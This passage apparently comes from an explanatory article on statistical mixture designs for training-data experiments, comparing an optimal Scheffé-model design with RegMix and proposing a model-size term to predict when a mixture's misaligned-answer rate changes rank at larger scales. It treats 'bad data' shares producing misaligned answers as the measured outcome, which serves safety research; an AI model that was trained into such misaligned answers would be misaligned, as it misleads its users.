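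The practical gain was much smaller. In simulations, the optimal design needed about a quarter fewer runs than RegMix's to rank mixtures equally well. One probable reason is that the test used ordinary blends, which random sampling already covers well, while the 13-fold figure also counts extreme mixtures that nobody would use. The simulations also assumed that the fitted Scheffé model was correct, which favours a design built for that model. If a behaviour appeared only above some threshold share of bad data, runs at 0%, 50% and 100% could fail to locate the threshold. No one has yet tested the new design by training models with it.

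Their most useful idea for the problem of scale is a proposal for future work, to make model size part of the experiment. In the simplest version, let s be the number of tenfold increases in size above the smallest model, and let the effect of each domain change with s:

E(Y) = Σ (βᵢ + γᵢs)xᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

If every γᵢ has the same value γ, size adds γs to every mixture's score, because the shares add up to 1, so the ranking from small models holds at every size. If the γᵢ values differ, the ranking can change, and the formula predicts the size at which it does. Suppose one dataset gives a misaligned-answer rate of 10% in the smallest model and another gives 12%, and each tenfold increase in size adds 1 point to the first rate and subtracts 1 from the second. Both datasets give 11% in a model ten times as large, and the first is worse in larger models.

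The same approach works for factors other than data, with an interaction between size and each training choice. Two sizes are enough to estimate the γs, and a third shows whether the change follows a straight line. Developers can combine a few runs at the larger sizes with many at the smallest, as in multi-fidelity estimation. The largest model is still larger than any size tested, so any prediction of its behaviour is an extrapolation. But a developer who writes down the prediction before the final run can use that run to check it.
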